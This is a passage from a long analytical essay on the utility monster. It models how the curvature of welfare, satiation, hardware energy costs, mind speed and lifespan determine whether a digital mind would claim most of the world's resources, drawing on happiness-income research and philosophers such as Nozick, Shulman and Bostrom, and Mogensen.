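The share that maximizes total welfare depends on how the monster's marginal welfare compares with the highest average welfare per unit that a person can yield. A person's average, ln *r* divided by *r*, is highest at 2.72 units, where it is 0.37. As long as another unit adds more than 0.37 to the monster's welfare, the total is higher if the monster gets the unit and the person gets nothing. The monster's marginal welfare, 1,000/*m*, doesn't fall to 0.37 until it holds 2,718 units. The remaining 282 units support about 104 people at 2.72 units each, and the other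 896 people die.

| Division | Monster's units | People alive | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal marginal welfare | 1,500 | 1,000 | 7,719 |
| Highest total | about 2,718 | about 104 | 8,011 |
| Everything to the monster | 3,000 | 0 | 8,006 |

If *A* were just over 1,100 instead of 1,000, total welfare would be highest with none of the people alive. The monster would then take everything, even though a being with logarithmic welfare would be expected to take about half. More resources would help here, unlike in the constant-curvature model. With *A* = 1,000, all 1,000 people survive once the stock passes about 5,437 units.

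These numbers depend on the harsh assumption that a life at the bare minimum is worth nothing. Suppose instead that just being alive is worth 5, so that a person with *r* units has a welfare of 5 + ln *r*. Average welfare per unit is then highest at exactly 1 unit, where it is 5. With *A* = 1,000, everyone lives and keeps 1.5 units, as the original rule implies. Between *A* = 2,000 and *A* = 10,000, everyone lives on exactly 1 unit, because the monster gains enough to justify taking everything above that but not enough to justify letting people die. Above *A* = 10,000, people begin to die, and at 15,000 none are left.

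So the human end of the curve protects people much better if a bare life is good. It still doesn't protect them against every value of *A*, because the best average is finite and a sufficiently efficient monster can beat it.

### Does it still count as a monster?

Some of the argument about diminishing returns has been about what the term means. In May 2007, an editor on *Talk:Utility monster*, the discussion page for Wikipedia's article, objected that the thought experiment fails because, as resources run down, diminishing returns would guarantee that the monster's efficiency fell and everyone else's rose. He later gave the example of french fries, each of which gives less utility than the one before.

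Wikipedia's article later defined the monster as a being that gets "as much or more utility from each additional unit" as from its first, which ruled out this objection. In August 2013 an anonymous editor challenged the definition, having found no source for it and nothing in Nozick about the monster being free of diminishing returns. The editor added that the definition would not even imply giving the monster everything, since it leaves out how the monster's gains compare with other people's. The same editor removed the definition in January 2014. A little over a year earlier, Ghatanathoah had interpreted Nozick in the disputed way on LessWrong.

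The 2013 editor was right that steady returns are not enough, as Barta's Sub-optimal type shows. The french-fry objection is right that the monster's advantage shrinks as it eats, but its conclusion is far too strong. At η = 0.5, the advantage shrinks with every unit, yet the monster still ends up with 99.2% of the world.

The word "monster" can reasonably be reserved for beings that take everything. A being that gets more only until its marginal welfare matches everyone else's is like a starving man who eats before a full one, and the starving man would not normally be called a monster. Barta calls beings with diminishing returns "partial" monsters, but he defends most of what they take on similar grounds. He points out that a tall person needs more food than a short one and that a dying patient gets attention before someone with a minor injury, and he regards such inequalities as temporary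 and unobjectionable.

But the starving man is full after a meal or two, and then the others eat, whereas in the constant-curvature model the monster's share stays at *A*^(1/η) times a human's however large the total is. At η = 0.5, each human still gets a trillionth of what the monster gets when the world is a thousand times richer.

Nozick's phrase "any sacrifice" favours the strict usage of "utility monster", but his objection does not depend on it. People left with $79 out of $10,000 have much the same complaint as people left with nothing, whether or not the being that has the rest is called a utility monster.

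## Why human returns diminish, and whether a designed mind's must

In those calculations, the monster's welfare function had the same curvature, η, as the humans'. The monster received a tiny share of the world's resources at η = 1.26 and 99.2% of them at η = 0.5, so it matters where the value of η comes from. Economists have measured η only in humans. Their estimates could reflect what money buys, how human minds respond to it, or the nature of welfare itself, and only the last would have to apply to a designed mind.

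### The human estimate

The figure of 1.26 comes from *The Marginal Utility of Income* by Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007). They used six large surveys of self-reported happiness or satisfaction, covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 10, kept respondents aged 30 to 55, and controlled for age, sex, education, marital status and work. Then they found the η that best fitted the relation between the answers and household income. The estimates from individual surveys ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. The estimates were nearly the same for men and women, and for older and younger people.

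This agreement is impressive because estimates from other methods vary so widely. According to Layard and colleagues, those based on how people gamble or buy insurance range from 0 to 10 or higher.

A curvature of 1.26 is close to 1, the logarithmic case, but it puts a ceiling on welfare, whereas logarithmic welfare rises without limit as income grows. Suppose that near the average income, each 1% increase in income adds 0.006 points to a person's satisfaction, which is around the middle of the survey results. The table gives the total gain in satisfaction from raising a person's income above the average.

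| Income, as a multiple of the average | Gain in points if η = 1 | Gain in points if η = 1.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 4.14 | 1.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.29 | 2.24 |
| Any amount | No limit | 2.31 |

The two curves are hard to tell apart at most people's incomes. They differ enormously for a being with a million times the average income, but the surveys include nobody that rich, and Layard and colleagues excluded the 5% of people whose incomes were highest for their circumstances and the 5% whose incomes were lowest.

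### A logarithm is not a plateau

Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, found no support for the claim, made by many researchers, that income stops adding to happiness once people have met their basic needs. They tested several thresholds between $8,000 and $25,000 a year. Across 155 countries, average satisfaction rose with the logarithm of income per head, and rose more steeply above $15,000 than below it. Within countries, the slope was steeper among richer households than among poorer ones in 61 of the 98 places they compared. In a 2007 poll of 1,014 Americans, 35% of those with household incomes under $10,000 called themselves very happy, compared with 60% of those at $100,000 to $150,000 and everyone above $500,000, though that top group had only eight people.

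Stevenson and Wolfers concluded that if there is a satiation point, an income beyond which more money goes with no more welfare, nobody has reached it yet. The welfare added by each extra dollar can fall towards zero without any such point. On a logarithmic curve it does, but every doubling of income still adds the same amount of welfare.

The best-known plateau comes from a 2010 study by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton. They analysed more than 450,000 responses to a US survey that asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day's feelings, and found that these feelings stopped improving above an income somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth prompted 33,391 working Americans on their phones, several times a day, to report how they felt at that moment. He found instead that their feelings improved steadily with the logarithm of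 income.

The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, whose happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly moved. Around the middle of the distribution the logarithmic rise continued, and among the happiest 30% it became steeper. The yes-or-no questions had missed these increases because most people with good incomes were already giving the happiest answers available. They suggest that the misery left above $100,000 may have causes that money does not relieve, such as bereavement or depression.

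All these effects are small. The median happiness of people with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 differed by about five points on a 100-point scale. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* lists several studies, based on the American Time Use Survey and other data, that found no relation between income and daily happiness.

*Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper* (Capra and Kniesner, 2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from the joint reanalysis, that marginal utility is no lower at high incomes than at low ones. This appears to confuse gains per unit of *log* income with gains per dollar. At the 30th percentile of happiness, the slope per unit of log income was 1.33 below $100,000 and 1.21 above it, which implies that someone on $200,000 gains less than a quarter as much from an extra dollar as someone on $50,000. The slope would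 have had to quadruple between those incomes for a dollar to add as much happiness at the higher one.

### The very rich

Few surveys include enough rich people to show what happens at high incomes. Only 0.67% of people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, one of the six surveys behind the 1.26 estimate, had incomes over $120,000, according to a study of millionaires by Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues. In 2024 Killingsworth compared the life satisfaction of his phone sample with that of two wealthy groups from earlier studies, millionaires from around the world and people from the Forbes list of the richest Americans. CBS News' *Yes, money can buy happiness* gives average ratings of about 4 out of 7 for people earning $30,000 or less, above 5 for those earning about $500,000, and close to 6 for multimillionaires. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*,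 the gap between the wealthy and people earning $70,000 to $80,000 was nearly three times the gap between that middle group and people on low incomes.

A gap that large is hard to explain with a curvature of 1.26. If a low income is $25,000 and a middle one is $75,000, going from the middle income to an infinite one would add only about three times as much welfare as going from low to middle. On a logarithmic curve, an income of about $2 million a year would add that much. So human curvature may be closer to 1, or even lower, at high incomes. But the wealthy may also differ from other people in health, temperament or luck, and Killingsworth does not claim that money caused the whole difference. Asked whether happiness might eventually plateau, he told CBS News that it was "hard to say".

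### What a satisfaction scale can show

These estimates all treat the steps on a satisfaction scale as equal. Suppose reported satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, but each step up the scale represents a larger gain in true welfare than the last. If true welfare grows exponentially with the reported number, the two effects cancel out and welfare is proportional to income. The survey answers would be the same, but η would be 0 instead of 1.

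Layard and colleagues tested for this kind of distortion in several ways, one of which used the random year-to-year variation in each person's answers. If this variation is really equally large for happy and unhappy people but looks smaller near the top of the scale, then the scale must be compressed there. It did look smaller, but correcting for this only lowered η from 1.26 to 1.24. The correction is small because income moves people so little along the scale. In the German data, quadrupling income raises satisfaction by about one point. The small correction is reassuring for tax policy, which concerns ordinary incomes, but we can infer very little from it about a being whose welfare is supposed to be far beyond anything a human would call 10.

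### How people satiate

Welfare returns diminish partly because people who spend sensibly take their best opportunities first, which has nothing to do with psychology. The rest of the decline comes from the way people respond to what they already have.

Appetite is the simplest case. Hunger makes food pleasant, and the pleasure fades as the stomach fills. Tolerance weakens the response to a repeated stimulus, such as a drug, and boredom makes people lose interest in an activity they used to enjoy. Adaptation is slower, so a raise feels good for some months before a person comes to expect it. People also compare themselves with others, so an income feels high or low depending on what the neighbours earn.

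Comparison also complicates dividing resources, because the rule of equal marginal welfare assumed that people care only about their own share. If Ada enjoys being ahead of Ben and he minds being behind, each note she gets raises her welfare but lowers his. *Economic development and emotional well-being* describes the Easterlin paradox, the observation that average satisfaction in the United States showed no clear upward trend despite decades of growth. Comparison is one proposed explanation, since nobody gets ahead if everyone's income rises together. Stevenson and Wolfers dispute the paradox itself.

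Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, explain adaptation and comparison together. They model happiness as a measuring instrument that evolved to rank alternative actions. The instrument has a limited range and cannot register very small differences. If one fixed scale had to cover everything from starvation to great wealth, the difference between two ordinary options would hardly show on it. The instrument is more useful if its midpoint moves to what a person can currently expect to achieve. The best evidence about that is the person's own past and the success of others in a similar position. In the model, this produces both habituation and envy, and happiness keeps returning to its long-run average.

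In the model's pure form, a permanent raise brings only a temporary gain in happiness, so someone who wants to stay above their moving midpoint needs repeated raises. With a raise of 10% every year, their income after 50 years would be 117 times what it was at the start. Real adaptation seems to be less complete, since richer people are still somewhat more satisfied on average.

Burnham and Phelan (2023), in *Biological welfare economics*, argue more generally that natural selection shaped human emotions only to change behaviour in ways that help reproduction. If that is right, satiation reflects what was useful to our ancestors, and we have no reason to expect it in every being that has welfare. Satiation is also useful apart from reproduction, because any mind with several needs has to stop attending to one of them at some point. An animal that never tired of eating might forget to drink.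 But the animal's motivation could shift from food to water without its enjoyment of food declining.

### Designing satiation out

Shulman and Bostrom argue that designers could loosen these restrictions in digital minds. Such a mind might never get bored or build up tolerance, so it could enjoy intense pleasures indefinitely, and it could also be free of most human suffering. They call this shift in the share of time spent in pleasure and pain "hedonic skew". Advanced technology could do something similar for humans, but they expect it to be harder, because it might require brain surgery or elaborate drugs, and because a drastic change could destroy the person it was meant to help.

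They also suggest, more tentatively, that digital minds could have a wider hedonic range, with pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. They argue that a few seconds in a fire could end an ancestor's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating could improve those chances nearly as much. Evolution would therefore have favored making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. A designer could make pleasures as good as the worst torments are bad, and perhaps better.

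The argument makes it plausible that pleasure could be more intense than any human pleasure, but its only indication of how much more is the comparison with pain. The gain from skew is easier to bound. If a human spends one waking hour in a hundred in their best state, a mind that is always in that state gets a hundred times as much of it per waking hour, and skew alone cannot increase this further.

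Neither change gives a mind constant returns to resources. Suppose a digital mind feels the same bliss every hour and never gets used to it. The thousandth hour is then as good as the first, but once the mind has enough resources to sustain its bliss for an hour, more resources don't improve that hour. To keep gaining, it would have to use them for more hours or for greater intensity, which may require a larger mind. Skew and range mainly raise the efficiency factor *A*, and they lower η only if the mind also has a way to benefit from the next unit of resources.

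### Reward that never fills

Some animals already seem to have a reward that does not satiate. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain pressed a lever to give themselves a brief electric current. One rat pressed it more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. Olds later found that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region that regulates hunger and thirst, kept pressing until they were exhausted. A rat that works for food eventually gets full, but the current bypasses the stomach and any signals it sends.

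The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson later argued that wanting a reward and liking it depend on partly separate brain systems, so Olds and Milner had not necessarily found the brain's pleasure centres. Rats, like human infants, make recognisable facial movements when they taste something sweet or bitter, which lets researchers measure liking without relying on how hard an animal works. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that stimulation that made rats eat more did not make them show more liking for a sweet taste. In other experiments, rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, stopped seeking food but still reacted normally to sweetness.

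The lever-pressing therefore shows that wanting can continue without being satiated. If welfare consists of pleasure, this is weaker evidence than it first appears. Even if the rats did enjoy every press, they would be poor examples of utility monsters, because pressing the lever takes up all their time but hardly any resources.

### Desires and objective goods

The rats are harder to dismiss if welfare consists of getting what one wants. Each press satisfies a strong desire, then another appears. Some versions of the theory count a desire only if the being also endorses having it. Many addicts do not endorse their cravings, and it is doubtful whether a rat endorses anything. Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind probably could meet that requirement.

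A designer could make a mind whose desires take few resources to satisfy, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars, or for someone to press a particular red button at least once. Some philosophers would exclude such desires as unreasonable, but virtual reality could also satisfy close analogues of ordinary human desires for company, knowledge and achievement with few resources. A mind that only wants one press of a button is extremely efficient at turning resources into welfare, but it can't be a utility monster, because once the button has been pressed, more resources add nothing to its welfare.

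The same designer could make a mind that wants as many presses as possible, with every press mattering as much as the last. This mind has constant returns as long as each press takes the same amount of resources. Whether it takes everything depends on how strong the desire is, which is hard for desire theories to measure. A being's choices show how much it wants one thing compared with another, but multiplying the strength of all its desires by a million would change none of its choices.

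One response is to give every being an equal say, for instance by rescaling its welfare so that its worst possible outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1. Take the 1,000 people and 1,000 units from the earlier examples, with welfare of 1 − e^(−*r*) for each person. The button-presser would need all 1,000 units to get from 0 to 1, so each unit adds only 0.001 to its welfare. A person who already has an equal share gains 0.23 from another unit. The button-presser therefore gets nothing, because it is so hard to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom accept that equal-say methods would mostly rule out such super-beneficiaries, but they object that these methods could count a digital thermostat as much as a complex mind and would ignore the emotional force of a desire.

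Objective-list theories say that things such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and virtue make a life go better, and that their value does not depend entirely on how the being feels about them. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could have many of these goods to a superhuman degree. Such minds could have more friendships than humans can, with deeper and much longer-lasting bonds, and could have perfect moral motivation from the moment they began to exist.

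These goods need not all follow the same curve. Virtue may have a natural maximum, since a being that has never done wrong cannot improve on its record by spending more. Knowledge has no obvious maximum, though some facts are worth much more than others. Removing boredom wouldn't settle whether a thousandth friendship adds as much to a life as the first, because that is a question about the value of friendship. If the value of an objective good does diminish, it diminishes for every being that has the good, however that being's psychology is designed.

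### Discounting welfare twice

People's reactions to the monster may also depend on a mistake about diminishing returns. In *Intuitions about declining marginal utility* (Greene and Baron, 2001), subjects judged how desirable various distributions of money or life expectancy were. They were less sensitive to differences at the high end of each scale, as one would expect if money and years have diminishing returns. They also rated how good each outcome would be for an individual, then judged the distributions again with each person's outcome described by a utility rating instead of money or years.

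The ratings already reflected diminishing returns, so a step near the top should have counted as much as an equal step near the bottom. But the subjects discounted steps near the top a second time, by a similar amount. Greene and Baron argue that people take a sensible rule of thumb about goods and wrongly apply it to utility itself, and that this may explain one classic objection to utilitarian distributions.

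The effect on a case like the monster's could be very large. The slowly sated monster got a welfare of about 632,000 from resources that would have given 1,000 people about 632 between them. Suppose someone unwittingly replaces each being's welfare with the natural logarithm of one plus that welfare. The monster then scores 13.4 and the people 490 in total, so giving everything to the monster appears to produce much less welfare than giving it to the people, when it actually produces a thousand times as much.

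One could reply that the second discount is a moral judgement rather than a mistake. Many people think that a unit of welfare matters more when it goes to someone who has little, and Sen's argument required only that we give this some weight. But Greene and Baron found a similar pattern in one experiment with gambles, where people were averse to risking utility as well as money. Concern for the worse off does not easily explain that result if each gamble affected only one person.

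It is also possible that the subjects saw going from 80 to 90 as a smaller improvement in welfare than going from 10 to 20. Then their second discount was a reasonable correction to the scale, and surveys that treat equal steps in ratings as equal steps in welfare would underestimate η. The tests by Layard and colleagues point slightly the other way.

A single set of experiments is limited evidence, but it gives some reason to distrust a reaction to the utility monster that depends on comparing huge quantities of utility.

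They do less to weaken the reaction to what happens to everyone else, because nobody needs a utility scale to see what is wrong with living on $79 a year.

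## From energy to subjective time in one digital mind

A digital mind whose bliss never fades can use extra energy to have more hours of it, either by running for longer or by running faster. Both give it more subjective time, which is time as measured by the mind's own processing. A mind running a thousand times as fast as a human brain experiences a thousand subjective years in one calendar year.

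Whether a digital mind's welfare rises in proportion to the energy it receives depends on three conversions. Energy converts to computation at a constant rate if the mind adds more chips of the same kind, and at a falling rate if it runs the same chips faster. Computation converts to subjective time at a constant rate, because a subjective second of a given mind takes the same number of operations at any speed. Subjective time converts to welfare at a constant rate only if later years are as good as earlier ones and count for as much.

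### What a megawatt buys

NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt data centre built from its Vera Rubin systems at 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second, or about 0.6 trillionths of a joule per operation. An operation here is one addition or multiplication of 16-bit numbers. With less precise 4-bit numbers, the rating rises to 2 × 10^21 operations a second, or 0.05 trillionths of a joule per operation. These are peak rates, and real programs perform fewer operations a second.

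Nobody knows how many operations per second a computer would need to match a human brain. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. His estimates based on the brain's mechanisms ranged from 10^13 to 10^17, and he put the chance that more than 10^21 would be needed at under 10%.

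| Operations a second to match one brain | Brain-equivalents per megawatt, 16-bit | Brain-equivalents per megawatt, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 160,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 10^15 | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| 10^17 | 16 | 200 |
| 10^21 | 0.0016 | 0.02 |

The first three rows span five orders of magnitude, and the last row extends the range to nine. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so a megawatt would power 50,000 of them. A digital equivalent running at 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit hardware needs 625 watts, about thirty times as much as a human brain.

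A brain-equivalent is an amount of processing, and that much processing doesn't guarantee a mind, let alone one with welfare. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, notes that counting operations avoids the question of where one digital individual ends and another begins, but that we still need some idea of what the numbers mean. The 1,600 brain-equivalents in the second row could be 1,600 minds at human speed or one mind at 1,600 times human speed.

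Hardware still uses far more energy than the physical minimum. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least *k*_B × *T* × ln 2 of heat, where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, about 200 million times less than a 16-bit operation uses now. An operation erases many bits, so the real gap is smaller. If it erases a thousand, efficiency could improve 200,000-fold, and a megawatt could eventually run about 350 million brain-equivalents at 10^15 operations a second. The efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, a 200,000-fold improvement would take about 36 years.

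Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Reversible computers, which undo their steps instead of erasing the results, could in principle go below it.

No improvement in efficiency changes the shape of the welfare curve. Better chips produce more subjective time per joule, which raises the efficiency factor *A*, but ten times the energy still yields ten times the computation.

### Running faster

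Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions. At low speeds, they say, speed would increase almost in proportion to spending, but each further increase would cost more as speeds approached the limits of technology. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulated human brains, or "ems". Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed up to at least a million times human speed.

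His reason is that the brain consists of a huge number of slow parts working at once. Suppose one chip simulates a thousand neurons by working through them in turn. If each neuron gets its own chip instead, the simulated brain runs a thousand times as fast, although each chip runs at the same speed as before. The brain then draws a thousand times the power but gets through a subjective hour in a thousandth of the time, so the hour takes the same energy.

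In the book's *Scales* chapter, Hanson estimates the "top cheap" speed, the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed. Real neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest electronic circuits switch 10 billion times as fast. If simulating one neuron's firing took 10,000 circuit cycles, an em could run a million times as fast as a human brain. He adds that the top cheap speed could be lower if energy and cooling are expensive. They might well be, since at 625 watts per brain-equivalent, a mind running a million times as fast as a human would draw 625 megawatts.

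Once every neuron has its own processor, adding chips no longer helps, and the mind can speed up only if the chips run faster. Adding chips could stop helping much earlier because of communication between chips and steps that must happen in sequence. Roth and Martin explain in *(Low) Power and Energy* that the power a chip uses for switching is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. A faster clock also needs a roughly proportional increase in voltage, so power rises roughly with the cube of speed. Doubling a mind's speed this way takes about eight times the power for twice the subjective time, so each subjective hour uses about four times as much energy.

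In actual chips, power rises less steeply than the cube of speed. Roth and Martin list an Intel XScale processor that does about 13 times as much work per second in its fast mode as in its slow mode, using 90 times the power. If power rose with the cube of speed, the fast mode would need more than 2,000 times the power. Even so, each piece of work takes seven times as much energy in the fast mode.

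Running as slowly as possible also wastes energy, because transistors leak current even when idle. In the University of Cambridge's *Dynamic Frequency and Voltage Scaling Example (DVFS)*, a circuit at 1.8 volts uses 576 milliwatts at 400 megahertz and 211 at 100 megahertz, so each cycle takes 46% more energy at the slower speed. Lowering the voltage as well cuts the power at 100 megahertz to 64 milliwatts, and each cycle then takes less than half the energy it does at 400 megahertz. If leakage draws a fixed amount of power and the rest rises with the cube of speed, a subjective hour takes the least energy at the speed where leakage makes up two thirds of the total power.

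Above the speed that uses the least energy per unit of subjective time, a mind gets more subjective time from the same energy by running more slowly. Suppose a mind's power use rises with the cube of its speed, and it has to use up its energy by a fixed date. With eight times the energy it can run twice as fast, so its subjective time grows only with the cube root of energy, which corresponds to a curvature η of two thirds. Without a deadline, the same mind could run eight times as long at its original speed and get eight times the subjective time, which corresponds to a curvature of zero.

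### Whether a faster mind gains welfare

All this assumes that a subjective year is worth the same however fast the mind runs. Shulman and Bostrom think that subjective time correctly measures how much welfare a longer life adds. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, argues that no known account of subjective duration makes this plausible.

Mogensen argues against the claim that how long a pain or pleasure feels matters in itself. Thinking that a five-minute pain lasted six minutes doesn't make it worse, so for the claim to hold, felt duration has to be more than a belief about how much time has passed. On one theory, an event feels longer when more conscious thought accompanies it. But it seems odd that a pain should be worse just because the sufferer's thoughts moved faster during it. On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer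 when it contains more of them. Mogensen can see only one reason why the number of frames would matter: more closely packed bursts of pain would fill more of the available time. In that case, the pain is worse because it takes up more clock time.

Many people reply that slowing down the hardware that runs a simulated person surely makes the person's life no better or worse, because the person can't tell the difference. Mogensen rejects this inference in *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of the paper. A constant pain lasting two seconds could match one lasting one second at every corresponding instant, so that the sufferer couldn't tell any pair of corresponding instants apart, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

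Mogensen's view strangely implies that halving a simulation's clock speed would double the welfare of everyone in it without changing any of their thoughts. A reader of the summary pointed out that a slower clock lengthens the pauses between signals inside a processor but doesn't slow the signals themselves. It is hard to see why those pauses should matter more than time spent unconscious, so this seems a good objection for hardware of that kind. If welfare depends on how much time experience actually fills, and each step of the computation fills the same amount, then total welfare is proportional to the number of steps. Subjective time would then be the right measure, for a reason Mogensen could accept.

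Whether a digital mind benefits from running faster also depends on what welfare is. Mogensen focuses on pleasant and unpleasant sensations. If welfare instead consists of satisfied desires, or of goods such as knowledge and achievement, a fast mind benefits because it gets more done in the same time. A mind that finishes a lifetime's research in a month has achieved as much as one that takes forty years.

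Mogensen suggests a 10 to 30% chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally, lower than the 70% that the philosopher Jason Schukraft gave in 2020. He also allows that speed might change something else that matters, such as how intense a feeling is. If he is right about sensations, a purely hedonic mind gains little or nothing from running faster. But it still gains from running longer at the same speed, since that adds both clock time and subjective time.

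### Living longer

Suppose a mind has a stock of *x* units of energy and can decide how long to live. In each period it uses *c* units and gets welfare *U*(*c*), with diminishing returns. Its stock lasts for *x*/*c* periods, so its lifetime welfare is

(*x*/*c*) × *U*(*c*) = *x* × *U*(*c*)/*c*.

The mind does best by choosing the *c* with the highest welfare per unit, *U*(*c*)/*c*. This choice doesn't depend on *x*, so a mind with twice the stock lives twice as long at the same standard of living and gets twice the welfare. Its lifetime returns are constant, however quickly *U* flattens within a period.

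If *U*(*c*) = ln *c*, one unit per period gives the mind a welfare of zero, and less than that makes its life bad. Welfare per unit is highest when *c* is *e* (about 2.72), which gives a welfare of exactly 1 in each period. The mind's lifetime welfare is then *x*/*e*, or about 0.37*x*.

| Stock | Welfare if life lasts 1 period | Welfare if life lasts 100 periods | Welfare if the mind chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
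| 1,000 | 6.9 | 230 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 461 | 3,679 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 921 | 367,879 |

This result holds even if welfare in each period has a ceiling. If *U*(*c*) is 2 − 1/*c*, the mind's welfare in any period can't exceed 2. The mind does best by using one unit per period, which gives it a welfare of 1 each time. Its lifetime welfare then equals its stock, so it has no limit as the stock grows.

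Such a mind can be dangerous to others even if it is not especially efficient. Suppose the mind with logarithmic welfare joins the 1,000 people of the earlier examples, whose welfare is 1 − e^(−*r*). Every unit it receives adds 0.37 to its lifetime welfare, and a person's marginal welfare falls to 0.37 at one unit. Maximizing total welfare therefore gives each person one unit and the mind the rest, which is nothing if the stock is 1,000 units and 999,000 if it is a million. If each of the mind's periods gave three times as much welfare, every unit would be worth 1.1 to it, more than a first unit is worth to a person with nothing. The mind would then get everything, however large the stock. Tripling the efficiency of a being with logarithmic welfare and a fixed lifespan could never have that effect.

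People get diminishing welfare returns from resources partly because, unlike a digital mind, they can't turn more resources into proportionally more subjective time. Money buys some extra years through better food and medicine, but a person with a thousand times the average income doesn't live for 80,000 years.

### Longer lives of fixed length

Ponthiere, whose test for utility monsters was described earlier, studied the case where people can't choose how long they live. Suppose some people live for *K* periods and others for one, and everyone gets the same welfare from the same resources in each period. A long-lived person with *x* units for their lifetime has *x*/*K* units per period and a lifetime welfare of *K* × *U*(*x*/*K*). Another unit adds *U*′(*x*/*K*), compared with *U*′(*x*) for a short-lived person with the same total. Equalising marginal welfare therefore gives the long-lived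 person *K* times as much in total, so both have the same standard of living while alive.

A life *K* times as long multiplies the lifetime curve's ceiling and satiation scale by *K*. The slowly sated monster, with its ceiling of 1,000,000 and satiation scale of 1,000, could therefore be a being that lives for 1,000 periods and satiates quickly in each one, with a ceiling of 1,000 and a satiation scale of 1 per period. It may be so dangerous simply because it lives a long time.

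Ponthiere then asked when a group of long-lived people would count as a collective monster, leaving each ordinary person at most a fraction *S* of an equal share. With *N* ordinary people and *O* long-lived ones dividing a stock *R*, an ordinary person gets *R*/(*N* + *O* × *K*), while an equal share would be *R*/(*N* + *O*). The group therefore counts as a monster if

*K* ≥ 1/*S* + (1/*S* − 1) × *N*/*O*.

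He applied this to Australia, where the median age at death is 84 for women and 78 for men. He split the population at the median and estimated that the longer-lived half lives about 40% longer. With *K* = 1.4, the condition holds for any *S* above 0.83. Long-lived Australians are therefore a collective monster if it is monstrous to leave other people 83% of an equal share, and Ponthiere thinks most of us would say it isn't. If the threshold were 10%, the longer-lived half would have to live 19 times as long as the others to count as a monster.

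Digital minds could have much larger values of *K*. At the 10% threshold, a single mind among 8 billion people would need to live 72 billion times as long as they do. In a larger group, each mind would need less time, and about 72,000 minds would be enough if each had a million human lifetimes of subjective time. They could live that long in 80 calendar years by running a million times as fast as a human brain. If clock time counts instead of subjective time, their speed doesn't lengthen their lives, and *K* is 1.

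### Stored energy and later years

Lifetime returns are constant only if the mind can save what it doesn't use. Uranium keeps for billions of years, but uncaptured sunlight is lost, and batteries slowly lose their charge. A mind that runs on energy it can't store has to use each day's supply that day, and its returns diminish within the day as before. Its long life gives it no greater claim to today's sunlight than a short-lived mind of the same kind has. A long-lived monster is dangerous mainly because it hoards. In the example with a million units, the mind uses fewer than three units per period and keeps the rest from everyone else for hundreds of thousands of periods.

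Later periods must also count as much as earlier ones. Suppose that, for whatever reason, each period is worth a fraction ρ less than the one before. The mind with logarithmic welfare should then live better early on and let its standard of living decline, and it should stop when a period's supply has fallen to 2.72 units. Treating time as continuous, its lifetime welfare comes to

(1/ρ) × ln(1 + ρ*x*/*e*).

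This is a logarithmic curve, so even a very small decline in the value of later periods brings back diminishing returns. The next table compares a 1% decline in value per period with a 1% loss of stored energy per period.

| Stock | Lifetime welfare, no losses | Later periods worth 1% less each | Store loses 1% per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 368 | 154 | 183 |
| 10,000 | 3,679 | 363 | 611 |
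| 1,000,000 | 367,879 | 821 | about 2,660 |

With the 1% decline, multiplying the stock by a thousand multiplies lifetime welfare by little more than five. A 1% risk per period of an accident that destroys both the mind and its store has the same effect on expected welfare. The decline hardly matters until the stock approaches *e*/ρ, which is 272 units if ρ is 1% and 272,000 if ρ is 0.001%. A mind that is well protected and never gets bored could have nearly constant returns over any amount of energy that a real society has to divide.

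Boredom that builds up over the years is one reason ρ might be above zero. Designers may be able to remove it, just as they could remove the boredom that sets in within an afternoon. Memory is a harder problem. If a mind keeps all its memories, and storing each period's memories adds the same small amount to the upkeep of every later period, then its total upkeep eventually grows with the square of its lifespan. A hundred times the energy would then support a life only about ten times as long. The mind could avoid this by forgetting, though some people would doubt that it is still living the same life once it no longer remembers its first million years.

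The derivation also adds up welfare period by period, which assumes that what happens in one period doesn't affect the value of another. *The Spaceship Problem Re-Examined* (Jouvet, Pestieau and Ponthière 2008) makes the same assumption and calls it standard, though it notes that the economist Antoine Bommier has questioned it. The paper models how many people should share a planet of limited size and for how long. If everyone has the same welfare in every period, a utilitarian planner in this model is indifferent between many short lives and a few long ones, as long as the total number of periods lived is the same. Someone who thinks the order of events in a life matters, with early effort leading to later success, will not accept this.

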